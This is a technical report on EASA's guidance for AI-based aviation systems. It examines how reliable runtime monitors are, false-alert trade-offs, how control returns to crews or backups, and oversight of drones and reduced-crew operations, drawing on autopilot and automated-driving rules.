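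A model that is well calibrated on average can also be overconfident in particular conditions. In a hypothetical example, a landing aid reports 95% confidence on each of 1,000 approaches and is right on 950 of them. If it was right on 880 of 900 daytime approaches but only 70 of 100 at dusk, 95% is far too high at dusk. The applicant should check calibration separately for the conditions that matter, and should not assume that it holds outside the ODD, where the confidence score also comes from a model operating in unfamiliar conditions.

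EASA separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data. A model trained without images of snow-covered runways has epistemic uncertainty, which adding such images would reduce. Sensor noise causes aleatory uncertainty, some of which will remain however much data the applicant collects. EASA expects the applicant to address gaps in knowledge during development and to assess how the remaining randomness affects the whole system. If noise often triggers a confidence monitor, the designer may need a better camera rather than more training data.

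### How reliable the monitors are

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were new to the network. The network made an error on about 20% of the images, by a strict standard for how closely its outline had to match the runway. The percentages in the second and last columns follow from their results.

| Monitor | Share of the network's errors caught | Share of all images wrongly rejected | Share of rejections that were real errors |
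|---|---|---|---|
| Range checks | 23% | 16% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution detection | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 7% | 38% |
| All three together | 48% | 31% | 24% |

Even together, the monitors missed about half of the errors and unnecessarily rejected nearly a third of all the images. The network was wrong on 20% of the images, so if a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of its rejections would be correct. The last column therefore shows that the first two monitors did little better than chance at finding errors.

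Input checks miss many of the network's errors partly because they are designed to detect images outside the expected conditions rather than wrong results. The network gave a correct result for nearly four in five of the images that failed the range checks, although the monitor in EXP-05 should still flag any image from outside the approach cone. 63% of the network's errors were on images that passed both the range checks and the out-of-distribution test, so an applicant that put all its effort into EXP-05 would leave most of the errors undetected. EASA describes the ODD as the region in which performance "is guaranteed", but such a guarantee can only apply to average performance.

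The team then degraded the images with blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness. Out-of-distribution detection now caught far more errors, often by rejecting nearly everything. With the mildest noise, the network was still right on 68% of the images, but the detector rejected more than 99% of them. With medium "frosted" blur, the network failed on 39% of the images, and the detector caught only about one in six of these failures. The monitor of internal values caught only 6% of the errors in strong noise, probably because the noise disturbed the values it relied on.

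These figures come from a small network, simple monitors and synthetic images that the team judged one at a time, so a commercial product could do much better. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

The DLR tests are closer to real operations. Torens and colleagues flew a drone twelve times in October 2022 and recorded 6,993 images. They deliberately left the ODD on some flights and blurred the view on the last one with transparent tape over the lens. They report that monitoring the ODD can support both performance and safety. However, the mannequins used to test the person detector stood on one airfield in good daylight, and the detector and its monitors ran on the same computer. The team notes that independent hardware would matter for certification, because a single computer fault could otherwise disable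 both the function and its monitor.

### False alerts

Even a monitor far better than these would produce mostly false alerts, because a well-planned operation rarely leaves its domain. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 landings, 100 fall outside the domain. A monitor that catches 99% of those and wrongly alerts on 1% of the rest would produce 99 correct alerts and 999 false ones.

| | Outside the domain | Inside the domain | Total |
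|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alert | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, or about 9%, are real. A pilot who makes 200 landings a year would get about two alerts a year, but only one real alert every five years, after about ten false ones.

If the designer makes every alert return control to the crew, there would be 1,098 takeovers, 999 of them from a function that was within its domain. Each takeover carries some risk, particularly near the ground. If that risk is the same for true and false alerts, the rule makes landings safer only if continuing outside the domain is more than about 11 times as risky as a takeover (1,098 takeovers divided by 99 true alerts). That may be true at 200 feet in fog, where the function could steer the aircraft away from the runway, but it is less obvious at 3,000 feet in clear weather.

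A function often still works outside its domain, which further weakens the case for the rule. If it failed in one out-of-domain landing in five, only about 20 of the 1,098 takeovers would prevent a failure. The rule also doesn't help with the landing that the monitor missed or with errors inside the domain.

To make half of the alerts real, the designer would have to cut the false-alert rate from 1% to 0.1% without missing more real cases. Improving detection from 99% to 100% would add one true alert and leave the share of alerts that are real at about 9%.

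### Whether newer texts give figures

Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, summarise the certification guidance as requiring "mandatory supervision" of environmental conditions during operation. For Issue 02, "mandatory" is too strong unless EASA has made the relevant objective, EXP-05, a condition of a particular project. Even then, an applicant could comply using a poor monitor, because the objective sets no numerical limit on how many breaches the monitor may miss.

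EASA also planned to draw on research for its means of compliance, particularly the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the two-year project as the MLEAP Consortium. Their *MLEAP final report* appeared in May 2024, two months after Issue 02. EASA describes the project's aim as finding concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. According to EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome*, the consortium tested promising methods on simple problems and then on aviation cases, and proposed a generic development pipeline.

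MLEAP should help an applicant set the limits that the monitors check, because it should provide better evidence of where a model performs well. Deciding how long a pilot needs between an alert and a takeover is a different problem, and EASA doesn't mention it in its descriptions of MLEAP.

The draft rules may be firmer. In Halldale, Andrew Mitchell lists the operational domain and AI-based risk assessment among the main subjects of NPA 2025-07, and monitoring requirements would fit under either. Neither EASA's notice for the NPA nor its announcement of proposed Issue 03 mentions thresholds or alerts. Monitoring could matter even more under Issue 03, which extends to operations with nobody present to notice a problem.

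### What the applicant has to decide

The monitoring objectives in Issue 02 set no thresholds. Torens and colleagues describe choosing a threshold as a trade-off, because a stricter one should improve the results that remain but makes the function unavailable more often. The safety assessment can determine how many breaches of the domain the monitor may miss. If undetected failures outside the domain must occur in fewer than one in 10 million landings, and one landing in 1,000 leaves the domain, the monitor must miss fewer than one breach in 10,000, assuming that every missed breach leads to a failure. The monitor in the earlier example misses one in 100. The acceptable number of false alerts depends on how well crews cope with them, which the applicant has to find out from the crews.

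The applicant also has to decide how long a breach must last before it counts. Suppose a camera takes 15 images a second and the monitor wrongly rejects 1% of them, with each error independent of the others. If a single rejection triggered an alert, a false alert would be almost certain during a one-minute approach of 900 images. Requiring three rejections in a row, which takes a fifth of a second, would reduce false alerts to about one landing in 1,100. The benefit would be smaller in practice because real errors tend to cluster, as glare that spoils one image usually spoils the next. A 1% false-alert rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the applicant says whether it applies to each image or to each landing.

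An aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute loses about 120 feet during a ten-second wait, which may be acceptable early in the approach but not just above the runway. The waiting time could reasonably shrink as the aircraft gets lower.

EXP-19 uses the word "timely" but sets no minimum warning time. A sensor may fail without warning, while fading light or a drift away from the approach path is often predictable. The DLR drone's geofence, a virtual boundary around the area where it could fly, had a separate indication for nearing its edge. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the ODD from data, using a method that could also give warning before a system leaves it.

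Early warning shrinks the usable domain. If the DLR drone climbed at 2 metres a second towards its 50-metre limit, a ten-second warning would have to start at 30 metres. The drone would be under a warning for the upper two-thirds of its permitted height range whenever it climbed at that rate.

The applicant decides whether an alert only informs the crew or also disengages the function. EXP-19 describes a user who receives information and takes corrective action. This suggests that the function need not switch itself off, but neither EXP-18 nor EXP-19 rules that out. In the DLR tests, software treated the detector's results as trustworthy only when both monitors found no problem, and the operator on the ground saw both the detections and the monitoring results on the video. A pilot near the runway has less time to weigh a runway outline against a warning not to trust it. Removing the outline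 would resolve the conflict, but in most of the false alerts it would also remove correct guidance.

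## Returning control to the crew

An alert from a monitor gives the pilots a reason to act, but something still has to steer or slow the aircraft until they do. The risk during those seconds depends largely on who starts the handover. A pilot who decides to take over is ready, one whose system warns that it is about to stop has some time to prepare, and one whose system stops without warning has none. These differences can exist even when the crew is at the controls and paying attention.

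### How control can come back

Issue 02 has no single objective on returning control, so an applicant has to assemble the guidance from several places.

| How control returns | Closest material in Issue 02 | What the applicant still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The crew takes over | The power to intervene at Level 2, HF-04 on vetoes, SRM-02 on switching off | Which related tasks come back together |
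| The system withdraws with warning | HF-06, EXP-18, EXP-19 and HF-31 to HF-33 | How long the warning lasts, and whether the system keeps the task until a pilot takes it |
| The system drops out without warning | HF-31, SRM-02 on backups, and the safety assessment | What state the aircraft may be in, and what controls it until a pilot does |

A warning helps with the handover only if it comes before the function stops. If the warning sounds as the function disengages, the pilots know what has happened but have had no time to prepare.

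Pausing the system could also be useful to a pilot who wants to think before taking over its whole task. In its guidance on the timing of explanations, EASA mentions a user who puts the system "on hold" before a decision or action, but it doesn't describe what the system should do while it waits. An auto-taxi system on hold could stop the aircraft. But if a system that manages speed in a descent froze the throttle at idle, the aircraft would lose speed as soon as the pilot levelled off. The applicant therefore needs to define a safe behaviour for the hold as well as for the takeover.

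### HF-06 step by step

Objective HF-06 gives the fullest account of how a system withdraws. It applies only at Level 2B and to complex situations in abnormal operations. EASA associates complexity with high workload, and its examples of abnormal conditions include system failures, extreme weather, closed airspace and strikes. These examples suit air traffic control better than a cockpit, but the steps for withdrawing work for both.

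The Level 2B descent system from the earlier example operates the throttle and airbrakes while the pilot controls pitch and bank. In this case, the aircraft is in cloud, and ice has begun to block the probes that measure airspeed.

The system should first work out which of its functions is compromised and how. In this example, the system could still do its job, but the information it relies on is unreliable. It can detect this if one probe disagrees with the others. But if two of three probes ice up together and give the same wrong value, the system might reject the only good probe.

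Next, the system should share the diagnosis with the crew. EASA wants it to take account of how busy the user is, choose the best available channel, and describe the problem at a level likely to "generate action". For example, "Airspeed unreliable, take thrust" is more likely to prompt action than "air data disagreement". The system should also make sure the fault is recorded and reported to technical staff for later analysis.

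The system should then find the root cause, including any fault in the services it depends on. Pilots who know that ice is responsible can expect the problem to clear in warmer air, and can distrust other instruments fed by the same probes. However, EASA limits the system to diagnosing problems within its allocation pattern, and the probes aren't part of the descent system. The most sensible reading is that a system may investigate its own inputs but should not try to diagnose the whole aircraft.

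The system should then describe a resolution, which may be its own withdrawal or the restart of a service using an emergency checklist. EASA accepts that the possible outcomes may be too varied to define in advance and says the important thing is to communicate the strategy to the user. EASA calls the system's proposals "recommendations", which suggests that the user decides whether to accept them. A pilot in a steep turn might argue that the system should keep controlling the throttle for another ten seconds, and under the corollary to HF-06 the system should be able to act on that argument. But the pilot would then be asking it to continue with data it has already judged unreliable. The applicant has to specify which withdrawals the crew can postpone and what the system uses in the meantime. The descent system could, for example, hold a fixed thrust setting, which doesn't require an airspeed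 reading.

The last step is to state the consequences of deactivating the system. EASA points out that users will foresee some effects but not others. For example, the pilot will expect to operate the throttle, but may not realise that the system was also checking the speed limit for the flaps and that nobody is now doing so.

EASA doesn't require the system to present these steps in order, and during a handover it probably shouldn't. A pilot who has to take the throttle within seconds needs to hear that instruction first, then any consequence that could cause immediate harm, with the root cause left for later. HF-06 also specifies what the system communicates, but not who controls the throttle in the meantime. A system could release the throttle at the first step, spend eight seconds giving a clear explanation, and still meet the objective as written.

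EASA doesn't provide even this guidance for Level 2A systems. For cases where Boeing's auto-taxi system meets a limit it can't handle, the applicant has to rely on the general monitoring objectives and on EASA's guidance for failures.

### Managing a failure

EASA's guidance on failure management consists of four short objectives, HF-31 to HF-34. Their wording does not limit them to one AI level, but the colour coding in chapter D determines which levels they apply to.

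Under HF-31, the system should diagnose the failure and give the user the pertinent information, including what went wrong, why, and how it affects the results. EASA suggests visual or auditory alerts that fit the existing design of the cockpit or control room. For large aeroplanes, it refers to CS 25.1322, the certification specification on crew alerts, which is stricter than HF-31 because it requires warnings and cautions to reach the crew through at least two senses. It also distinguishes warnings, which call for an immediate response, from cautions, which call for a later one. If the pilot must take the controls at once, the alert should therefore be a warning. An amber caution would be suitable only if a backup or the system itself can handle the task for a while.

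HF-31 can be met only if something still works well enough to diagnose the failure. A computer that has lost power, for example, can't report it. EASA writes "the system" in these objectives and "the AI-based system" in most of the others, so it probably allows the use of a separate conventional monitor. A simple monitor could check for a signal from the learned function several times a second and raise an alert if the signal stops. It couldn't explain why the function had failed, but it would detect a complete failure more reliably than the function itself could.

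Under HF-32, the system should propose a solution, such as a backup, a manual process or another source of information, with clear instructions for using it. EASA also wants users to know how long the repair is expected to take and where to get support. These details would help a control centre that has lost a planning tool for the afternoon, but they are of little use to a pilot on final approach, who needs to know only whether the function will return in time to be used.

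HF-33 covers how the system helps carry out the solution. It proposes a solution, the user confirms it, and the system then acts to resolve the failure. This works when most of the system is healthy, for instance when it can switch to a second camera. Waiting for confirmation also creates a delay, during which the aircraft may be without guidance. When the change is harmless and easy to reverse, an applicant could let the system switch immediately and tell the pilot afterwards.

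Under HF-34, the user should be told that the system logs its failures. Pilots can learn this in training, since it won't help them during a failure. The logs themselves are more useful, because they can show whether the design's assumptions about people were right. Under SA-03, the applicant sets target values and thresholds for checking that design assumptions hold in service, and under ORG-03 the organisation monitors events in operation. An applicant that assumed a three-second response could record the time from each alert to the first control input. If one takeover in five exceeded three seconds, the applicant would have to change the design or the training.

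A function may also recover. If the low sun that blinded a camera goes behind a cloud, the monitor may detect no fault until the sun comes out again a few seconds later. If the function resumed the task each time, the task could pass between the crew and the system several times in one approach. HF-31 to HF-34 do not cover when a system may resume a task. The safest default is for the function to stay disengaged until a pilot re-engages it, and to offer re-engagement only after its inputs have been normal for a set period.

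### Handing the task to a backup

Control can pass to a backup system instead of a person. Under Objective SRM-02, EASA suggests monitoring the learned function's output and, if it goes wrong, "passivation of the AI-based system with recovery through a traditional backup system". Passivation means making the faulty system harmless, usually by cutting it off from whatever it controls. EASA's example of a backup is a safety net.

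A conventional backup is probably the best way to handle a function that fails without warning, because it can respond in a fraction of a second. For the descent system, the backup could be an ordinary autothrottle that holds the last target speed. This gives the pilot warning and time to find out what happened before taking over.

The backup has to keep working in whatever conditions disabled the learned function. EASA says the safety requirements may include independence from the AI/ML constituent, but that wouldn't be enough in the icing example, because an autothrottle with no machine learning would still use the same blocked probes. A backup that held a fixed thrust setting would do less but would still work.

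A backup also divides the task, and the crew has to understand how. The autothrottle would control thrust but not the airbrakes, so the pilot would take over the airbrakes at once and perhaps thrust later. The applicant should define both handovers and state how long the backup can operate without help.

EASA doesn't expect every application to have this protection. Under SRM-01, the applicant decides whether the protection is needed based on how well the applicant has met the explainability and learning assurance objectives, any experience in service, the AI level, and how critical the machine-learning part is. EASA considers extra protection more likely to be needed at higher AI levels and for more critical functions.

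An applicant with strong learning assurance could therefore conclude that it doesn't need a backup under SRM-01. Its safety assessment would still have to cover power failures, broken sensors and other ordinary faults, which might require the same backup. EASA expressly rules out using a backup to compensate for a weak safety assessment.

### Whether EASA gives any figures

None of the objectives discussed here sets a minimum warning time before control changes hands, a limit on how sharply the aircraft may move during the change, or a state the aircraft must be in when it happens. Under HF-07, the system should leave the user "sufficient time" to act, but that objective applies when the pilot makes a poor decision, not when the system withdraws.

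NPA 2025-07 covers human factors, so its draft specifications are the most likely place for such limits to appear. EASA's notice for the NPA, its announcement of proposed Issue 03 and its September 2026 conference paper contain no figures. An applicant should check the drafts, and any special condition for its project, before setting its own values.

### Air France 447 and the problem of startle

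The loss of Air France flight 447 shows how badly an abrupt return of control can go, although its autopilot contained no machine learning. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. According to the July 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the airspeed readings then became inconsistent, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode with fewer protections. The captain was on a rest break, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

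The pilot flying announced almost at once that he had the controls. He then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, though the probes had been blocked for only a small part of that time. The crash killed all 228 people on board.

His reaction time would have satisfied almost any standard, but the crew didn't understand the situation. The BEA's explanation included the absence of a clear display showing that the computers had detected inconsistent airspeeds, the crew's lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, and the effect of startle. HF-31 addresses the missing display by calling for the system to tell the user what went wrong and why, but it doesn't prevent several things from changing at once, as they did here. An abrupt handover doesn't make an accident inevitable,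 since other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control, but it makes the outcome depend much more on the particular crew.

EASA later commissioned the Netherlands Aerospace Centre to research the subject. *Startle Effect Management* (2018) distinguishes startle, a reflex set off by a sudden, intense stimulus such as a loud alarm, from surprise, which occurs when events don't match what a person expected. The researchers also developed training that teaches pilots to manage their own reaction before they analyse the problem.

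The distinction between startle and surprise is useful to a designer because a less jarring alert can reduce startle but does little about surprise if the pilot had no idea that the function was near its limit. An early indication that conditions are getting worse could reduce that surprise. Training helps too, although a pilot who has practised one kind of failure many times may still be surprised by a learned function that fails in a new way. EASA warns that AI-based systems may fail in unexpected ways and that users may not be trained to recognise cascading failures.

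### What the autopilot rules require

Aviation already has a detailed rule on returning control, CS 25.1329, which covers the flight guidance system of large aeroplanes, including the autopilot and autothrust. Each pilot must be able to disengage both quickly, and the autopilot's disengage button must be on the control wheel or its equivalent. When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must receive a timely visual and aural warning that is distinct from all other warnings. Autothrust disengagement requires only a caution.

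The rule also limits the transient, the disturbance to the aircraft's control or flight path when the automation disengages. In normal conditions it can be no more than "minor", meaning the crew can deal with it easily and safety margins barely change. In rare conditions such as severe icing, or after a failure, it can be "significant". A significant transient may reduce safety margins and cause some injuries, but recovery must not require exceptional skill or strength.

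The limits matter because automation can hide a growing problem. Suppose one wing collects more ice than the other and the autopilot gradually applies more control to keep the wings level. The flight looks steady until the autopilot disconnects, and then the aircraft rolls. To reduce the roll, a designer can have the autopilot warn the crew about the growing correction or disengage before the correction becomes large. A learned function that controls the aircraft could hide a problem in the same way.

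EASA's acceptable means of compliance (AMC) for the rule gives pilot response times to assume when testing malfunctions. In climb, cruise, descent and holding, the test pilot waits three seconds after the "recognition point" before starting to recover. In manoeuvring flight and on approach, where pilots are expected to be more attentive, the delay is one second.

The recognition point is when a pilot in ordinary service would be expected to notice that something needs correcting, which may be well after the fault began. If a fault makes the aircraft roll at 5 degrees a second and the pilot would notice after one second, the bank reaches 20 degrees in cruise, or 10 degrees on approach, before recovery starts. With a subtle fault, most of the delay comes before recognition. A landing aid that drifts slowly towards a taxiway could take the aircraft a long way off course before the pilot notices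 and the one-second reaction time begins.

CS 25.1329 should apply to a learned function that flies the aircraft as part of the flight guidance system, just as it does to a conventional autopilot. It probably does not cover the auto-taxi system, because the rule concerns flight, and it probably does not cover Proxima's radio tasks either. An applicant could still propose the same limits for these functions by analogy and ask EASA to record the agreement in a certification review item.

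The assumed response times describe how soon a pilot starts a familiar action, such as levelling the wings, not how soon the pilot understands what has happened. A one-second response is therefore compatible with the Eurocontrol paper's figure of about 20 seconds for disrupted thinking. A designer could use both figures by requiring only a simple, well-practised action in the first seconds after a handover, then ensuring that the aircraft stays stable for at least another 20 seconds without the pilot having to make a difficult decision. By that standard, a learned function should not hand back the choice of a diversion airport at the same time as the throttle.

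### What the rules for automated cars require

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways and similar roads, now at up to 130 km/h. It specifies what happens between the warning and the takeover in more detail than CS 25.1329 does.

The car gives the driver a "transition demand", an instruction to take over. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop by itself before the event if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, it comes as soon as the system detects the need. The system keeps driving during the demand. Within four seconds, the alert must intensify and include a haptic warning, such as a vibrating seat, unless the car has already stopped.

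If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which slows it to a stop with the hazard lights on. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand began before starting the manoeuvre, unless there has been a severe failure, in which case it may start at once. The system should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the car would travel 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking, so it must detect a planned limit about 524 metres ahead.

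CS 25.1329 and Regulation No. 157 are amended over time, so an applicant should take exact figures from the version that applies to its project.

| | Issue 02 | CS 25.1329 and its AMC | UN Regulation No. 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Visual or auditory | Visual and aural, distinct from all others | Intensifies within 4 seconds, with a haptic warning |
| Time for the person | "Timely" | 3 seconds or 1 second after recognition, depending on the phase of flight | At least 10 seconds, except after a severe failure |
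| Limit on movement | None | Minor or significant transient, depending on conditions | Aim for braking of no more than 4 m/s² |
| If nobody responds | Not described | Not described | The car stops by itself |

The ten seconds don't apply directly to a cockpit. The regulation lets drivers stop watching the road, so they need longer to take back control than a pilot who is monitoring the aircraft. But a driver gets back one familiar task, while a pilot may have to work out which of several tasks the system has handed back.

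Aviation could borrow the order of events from the car's system, which warns the driver, keeps driving, and gives up control only when the driver takes over or the car has stopped. CS 25.1329 allows an autopilot to disconnect first and then warn the crew. That is reasonable for a failed autopilot, which may have no safe way to continue, but harder to justify for a learned function that has reached the edge of its domain and still works.

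Aircraft have no exact equivalent of stopping at the roadside. The nearest might be to hold altitude and heading in cruise, or to go around from an approach. Neither is always safe. Holding altitude and heading can take the aircraft into a mountain, and a go-around uses fuel and brings the aircraft back into other traffic. The applicant would have to define a minimum-risk manoeuvre for each phase of flight.

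### Air traffic control

A controller's task can't stop either, and neither of these rules sets a limit for returning it. Suppose a conflict-resolution tool lets one controller handle 20 aircraft at once instead of 14, and each aircraft takes 12 minutes to cross the sector. When the tool disengages, the controller still has 20 aircraft.

If supervisors immediately cut the flow of new arrivals to the manual rate, the number of aircraft in the sector would fall by one every two minutes, and the controller would be above the manual limit for 12 minutes. If they let no aircraft in, the controller would be above the limit for about three and a half minutes. A ten-second warning would make almost no difference. The service provider would need to reduce traffic in advance, keep a second controller available, or limit the sector to what one person can handle unaided, which would remove much of the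 benefit of the tool.

### A taxiing example

An invented case shows how the choices combine. A learned function is taxiing an aircraft at 20 knots (10.3 m/s) towards a stretch where snow covers the painted centreline it steers by. The monitor takes one second to confirm that the function is approaching its limit, and the pilot takes three more to react. The function keeps the aircraft at that speed until the pilot brakes at 2 m/s².

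In those four seconds, the aircraft covers 4 × 10.3 = 41 metres. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 10.3² ÷ (2 × 2) = 26 metres. The unrounded figures add up to about 68 metres, so the function must recognise the limit at least that far ahead for the aircraft to stop before the snow. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different distances.

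| Change to the example | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 68 m |
| The aircraft taxies at 30 knots | 121 m |
| A slippery surface halves the braking to 1 m/s² | 94 m |
| The pilot takes 10 seconds to react | 140 m |
| The function slows at 1 m/s² while it waits for the pilot | 50 m |
| The function brakes fully as soon as it confirms the limit | 37 m |

Slowing down while waiting saves 18 metres and still leaves the pilot free to overrule the system. Full braking saves more, but a false alert would stop the aircraft for no reason, perhaps with another aircraft close behind.

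The applicant can also calculate the maximum speed from the sensor's range. If the camera can recognise snow-covered markings only 50 metres ahead, the maximum is about 16 knots under the original assumptions. The applicant then has to limit the speed, improve the camera or let the function brake, because merely requiring a "timely" alert would not solve the problem.

Looking ahead doesn't help if the steering fails without warning. Suppose the aircraft is following a curve with a 50-metre radius at 10 knots and the nosewheel straightens. In the three seconds before the pilot reacts, the aircraft travels about 15 metres in a straight line and ends 2.3 metres outside the curve, which could use up most of the margin on a narrow taxiway. The applicant could reduce the error with a backup that holds the last steering angle or a lower speed limit in turns.

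### What the applicant has to specify

Unless the draft rules or a special condition supply the answers, an applicant has to settle these points itself and give EASA evidence for them:

- the minimum warning time in each phase of operation, and the human response time behind it
- whether the function keeps the task until a pilot confirms taking it, and which failures make that impossible
- what the aircraft does if nobody responds
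- the acceptable speed, attitude, trim, thrust and configuration at the moment of handover
- the largest disturbance that the handover may cause, in normal conditions and after a failure
- which tasks return together, and in what order if they return separately
- whether the alert is a warning or a caution, and the first words the crew hears or reads
- which failures the backup can survive, and how long it can hold the task
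- what the function does when the crew puts it on hold or overrides only part of its task
- when the function may offer to resume, and who has to agree

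## Returning control to people who were not watching

The response times in the autopilot rules assume a pilot who is awake, in the seat and following the flight. That assumption no longer holds at Level 3A. Under EASA's definition of safeguarded operation in Issue 02, the user steps in only "upon alerting" and may then regain full or partial authority. Before the alert, the user may know very little about what the system is doing.

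Much more depends on the handover when nobody is watching. Suppose a learned function fails 1,000 times over the life of a fleet, and its monitor detects 990 of those failures. A crew that was watching might notice seven of the other ten, but with nobody watching, all ten go unnoticed. If the people alerted to the 990 detected failures take over successfully 95% of the time, about 50 of those failures also go unresolved, for a total of about 60. A perfect monitor would only reduce that total to 50, while raising the success rate of takeovers to 99% would reduce it to 20.

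If the user regains only partial authority, they also have to work out which decisions are now theirs. A drone operator might get back the choice of landing site while the system keeps control of height and speed. The applicant should specify which decisions return to the user for each type of alert, because that is hard to work out just after being interrupted.

EASA's wording also ties the override to the alert. On a strict reading, an operator who happened to see smoke coming from a drone could not intervene until the system raised an alarm, and a system that failed to raise one would keep its authority. EASA probably didn't intend this, since the purpose of the override is safety. An applicant can avoid the problem by letting the user override the system at any time.

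### What the draft guidance says about Level 3

Proposed Issue 03, which contains EASA's guidance on operating at Level 3, was still a consultation draft in early October 2026. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two kinds of oversight for operations with a remote or absent end user. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors the operation in place of a human. EASA intends both to satisfy the human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the AI Act.

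Delegated oversight is hard to reconcile with Article 14, which calls for oversight by "natural persons". EASA has some leeway, because the Act only requires the Commission to take Article 14 into account when it writes aviation rules. Setting the limits that the oversight system enforces is arguably also a form of human oversight, but it doesn't let people respond to events they didn't foresee, and that ability is one of the main reasons for having a person there.

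For example, an oversight system for a delivery drone could check its height, battery and distance from a boundary, and land it if any of them passed a limit. Engineers could verify those rules with conventional methods. The system would not detect that a school sports day had filled the landing field with people. A learned function might recognise the crowd, but it would have its own operational design domain, and low sun could make both it and the function it was checking fail.

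EASA's overview in Issue 02 describes oversight at Level 3A as remote, but its boundary test mentions a pilot in the cockpit, so the level might also cover someone who is on board but resting. If an operator on duty doesn't answer an alert, the operation has no end user in the loop until they do. During that time it is Level 3B in practice, although it is still classified as 3A. A 3A system therefore needs a safe way to continue or stop without its operator.

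EASA's announcement of the draft, its September 2026 conference paper and the blog's account of the opening chapters mention neither a minimum takeover time nor a safe state for the aircraft to reach if nobody responds. An applicant should look for both in the draft's detailed objectives, particularly those on safety risk mitigation. According to the blog, the safety risk mitigation building block is now meant to manage the dangers of advanced automation that runs with little or no direct human oversight.

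#### Who is accountable

EASA wrote in Issue 02 that the end user stays accountable at Levels 1 and 2, but that accountability would need specific consideration at Level 3 because authority passes to the system. In its conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask "Who remains responsible for the decision or action in the case of advanced automation?" It doesn't give a general answer.

The blog describes the AI at Level 3 as "genuinely in charge", but a machine can't hold a licence or answer to an authority, so responsibility has to stay with a person or an organisation. It would be unfair to hold an operator accountable for a collision if the alert reached them two seconds before impact. The applicant could define who is accountable before the alert, during the handover and afterwards, and record when each alert reached the operator. Investigators could then tell whether the operator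 had a real chance to act.

### One operator and many drones

EASA's Level 3A example, an operator with a fleet of drones, doesn't specify the fleet's size or what happens when two drones need help at once.

Military research gives a rough idea of how many vehicles one person can supervise. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel manage 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16. The researchers also suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time. A limit of 12 or 16 won't carry over directly to delivery drones, which need attention for different reasons, but any applicant can measure how much of the time its operators are busy.

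The share of time an operator is busy is still a poor guide to how urgent alerts are handled. In a hypothetical fleet, each drone raises an alert once every two hours on average, the alerts are independent, and each takes the operator exactly two minutes. The share of alerts that have to wait then equals the share of time the operator is busy, and standard queueing theory gives the length of the wait.

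| Drones per operator | Time busy, and alerts that have to wait | Average wait for those alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 72 seconds |
| 20 | 33% | 90 seconds |
| 42 | 70% | 200 seconds |

With 42 drones, the operator is at the 70% limit, but seven in ten alerts have to wait, for more than three minutes on average. A drone flying at 15 metres a second would cover 3 kilometres in that time. Even with 10 drones, one in six alerts has to wait for over a minute.

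Alerts are not always independent, either. If interference with satellite navigation affected all 20 drones in the fleet at once, the last would wait 38 minutes for the operator, about as long as many small drones can stay in the air. Sorting alerts by urgency would shorten the wait for the most urgent ones but lengthen it for others. False alerts also lengthen the queue, because the operator has to check them to know they are false.

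Each drone therefore needs a safe action it can carry out alone, such as hovering, returning or landing at a site chosen in advance. If there was time, the operator could then improve on that action, for example by picking a better landing site. EU drone law, in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. A drone whose alert is waiting in a queue comes close to that definition, even if its authorisation assumes that an operator can step in.

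### EASA's research on smaller airline crews

An airliner has two pilots at the controls, and long flights carry a third or fourth so that some can sleep. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. Under single-pilot operations (SiPO), the aircraft would have only one pilot from take-off to landing. EASA commissioned a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study both in a research project called eMCO-SiPO.

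eMCO is not Level 3A in itself, because the pilot at the controls still monitors the flight and the automation need not contain any machine learning. But the sleeping pilot is in much the same position as a Level 3A user, having to take over a flight they haven't been following. If the pilot at the controls collapses, the sleeping pilot is the only person left who can fly the aircraft.

#### How the project worked and what it concluded

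The main question was whether eMCO could be as safe as normal two-pilot operations. According to EASA, the project aimed to develop a framework for assessing the risks of eMCO, investigate key hazards and ways to reduce them, and make a preliminary analysis of SiPO. EASA says the SiPO work drew on the literature and on commercial flights that already operate with one pilot.

The researchers also ran eMCO experiments in September 2024 in an Airbus A350-900 full-flight simulator in Munich. They examined workload, situation awareness and decision-making, in normal operations and when something failed. EASA describes the result as a qualitative assessment of the level of safety eMCO could reach. A separate part of the project looked at training, including emergency procedures and crew resource management.

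In June 2025, EASA published the project's conclusion that, within the limits of the research and with the current cockpit as a reference, an equivalent level of safety between eMCO and two-crew operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA would need more research and new technology before it could recommend going further with single-pilot flights on large airliners.

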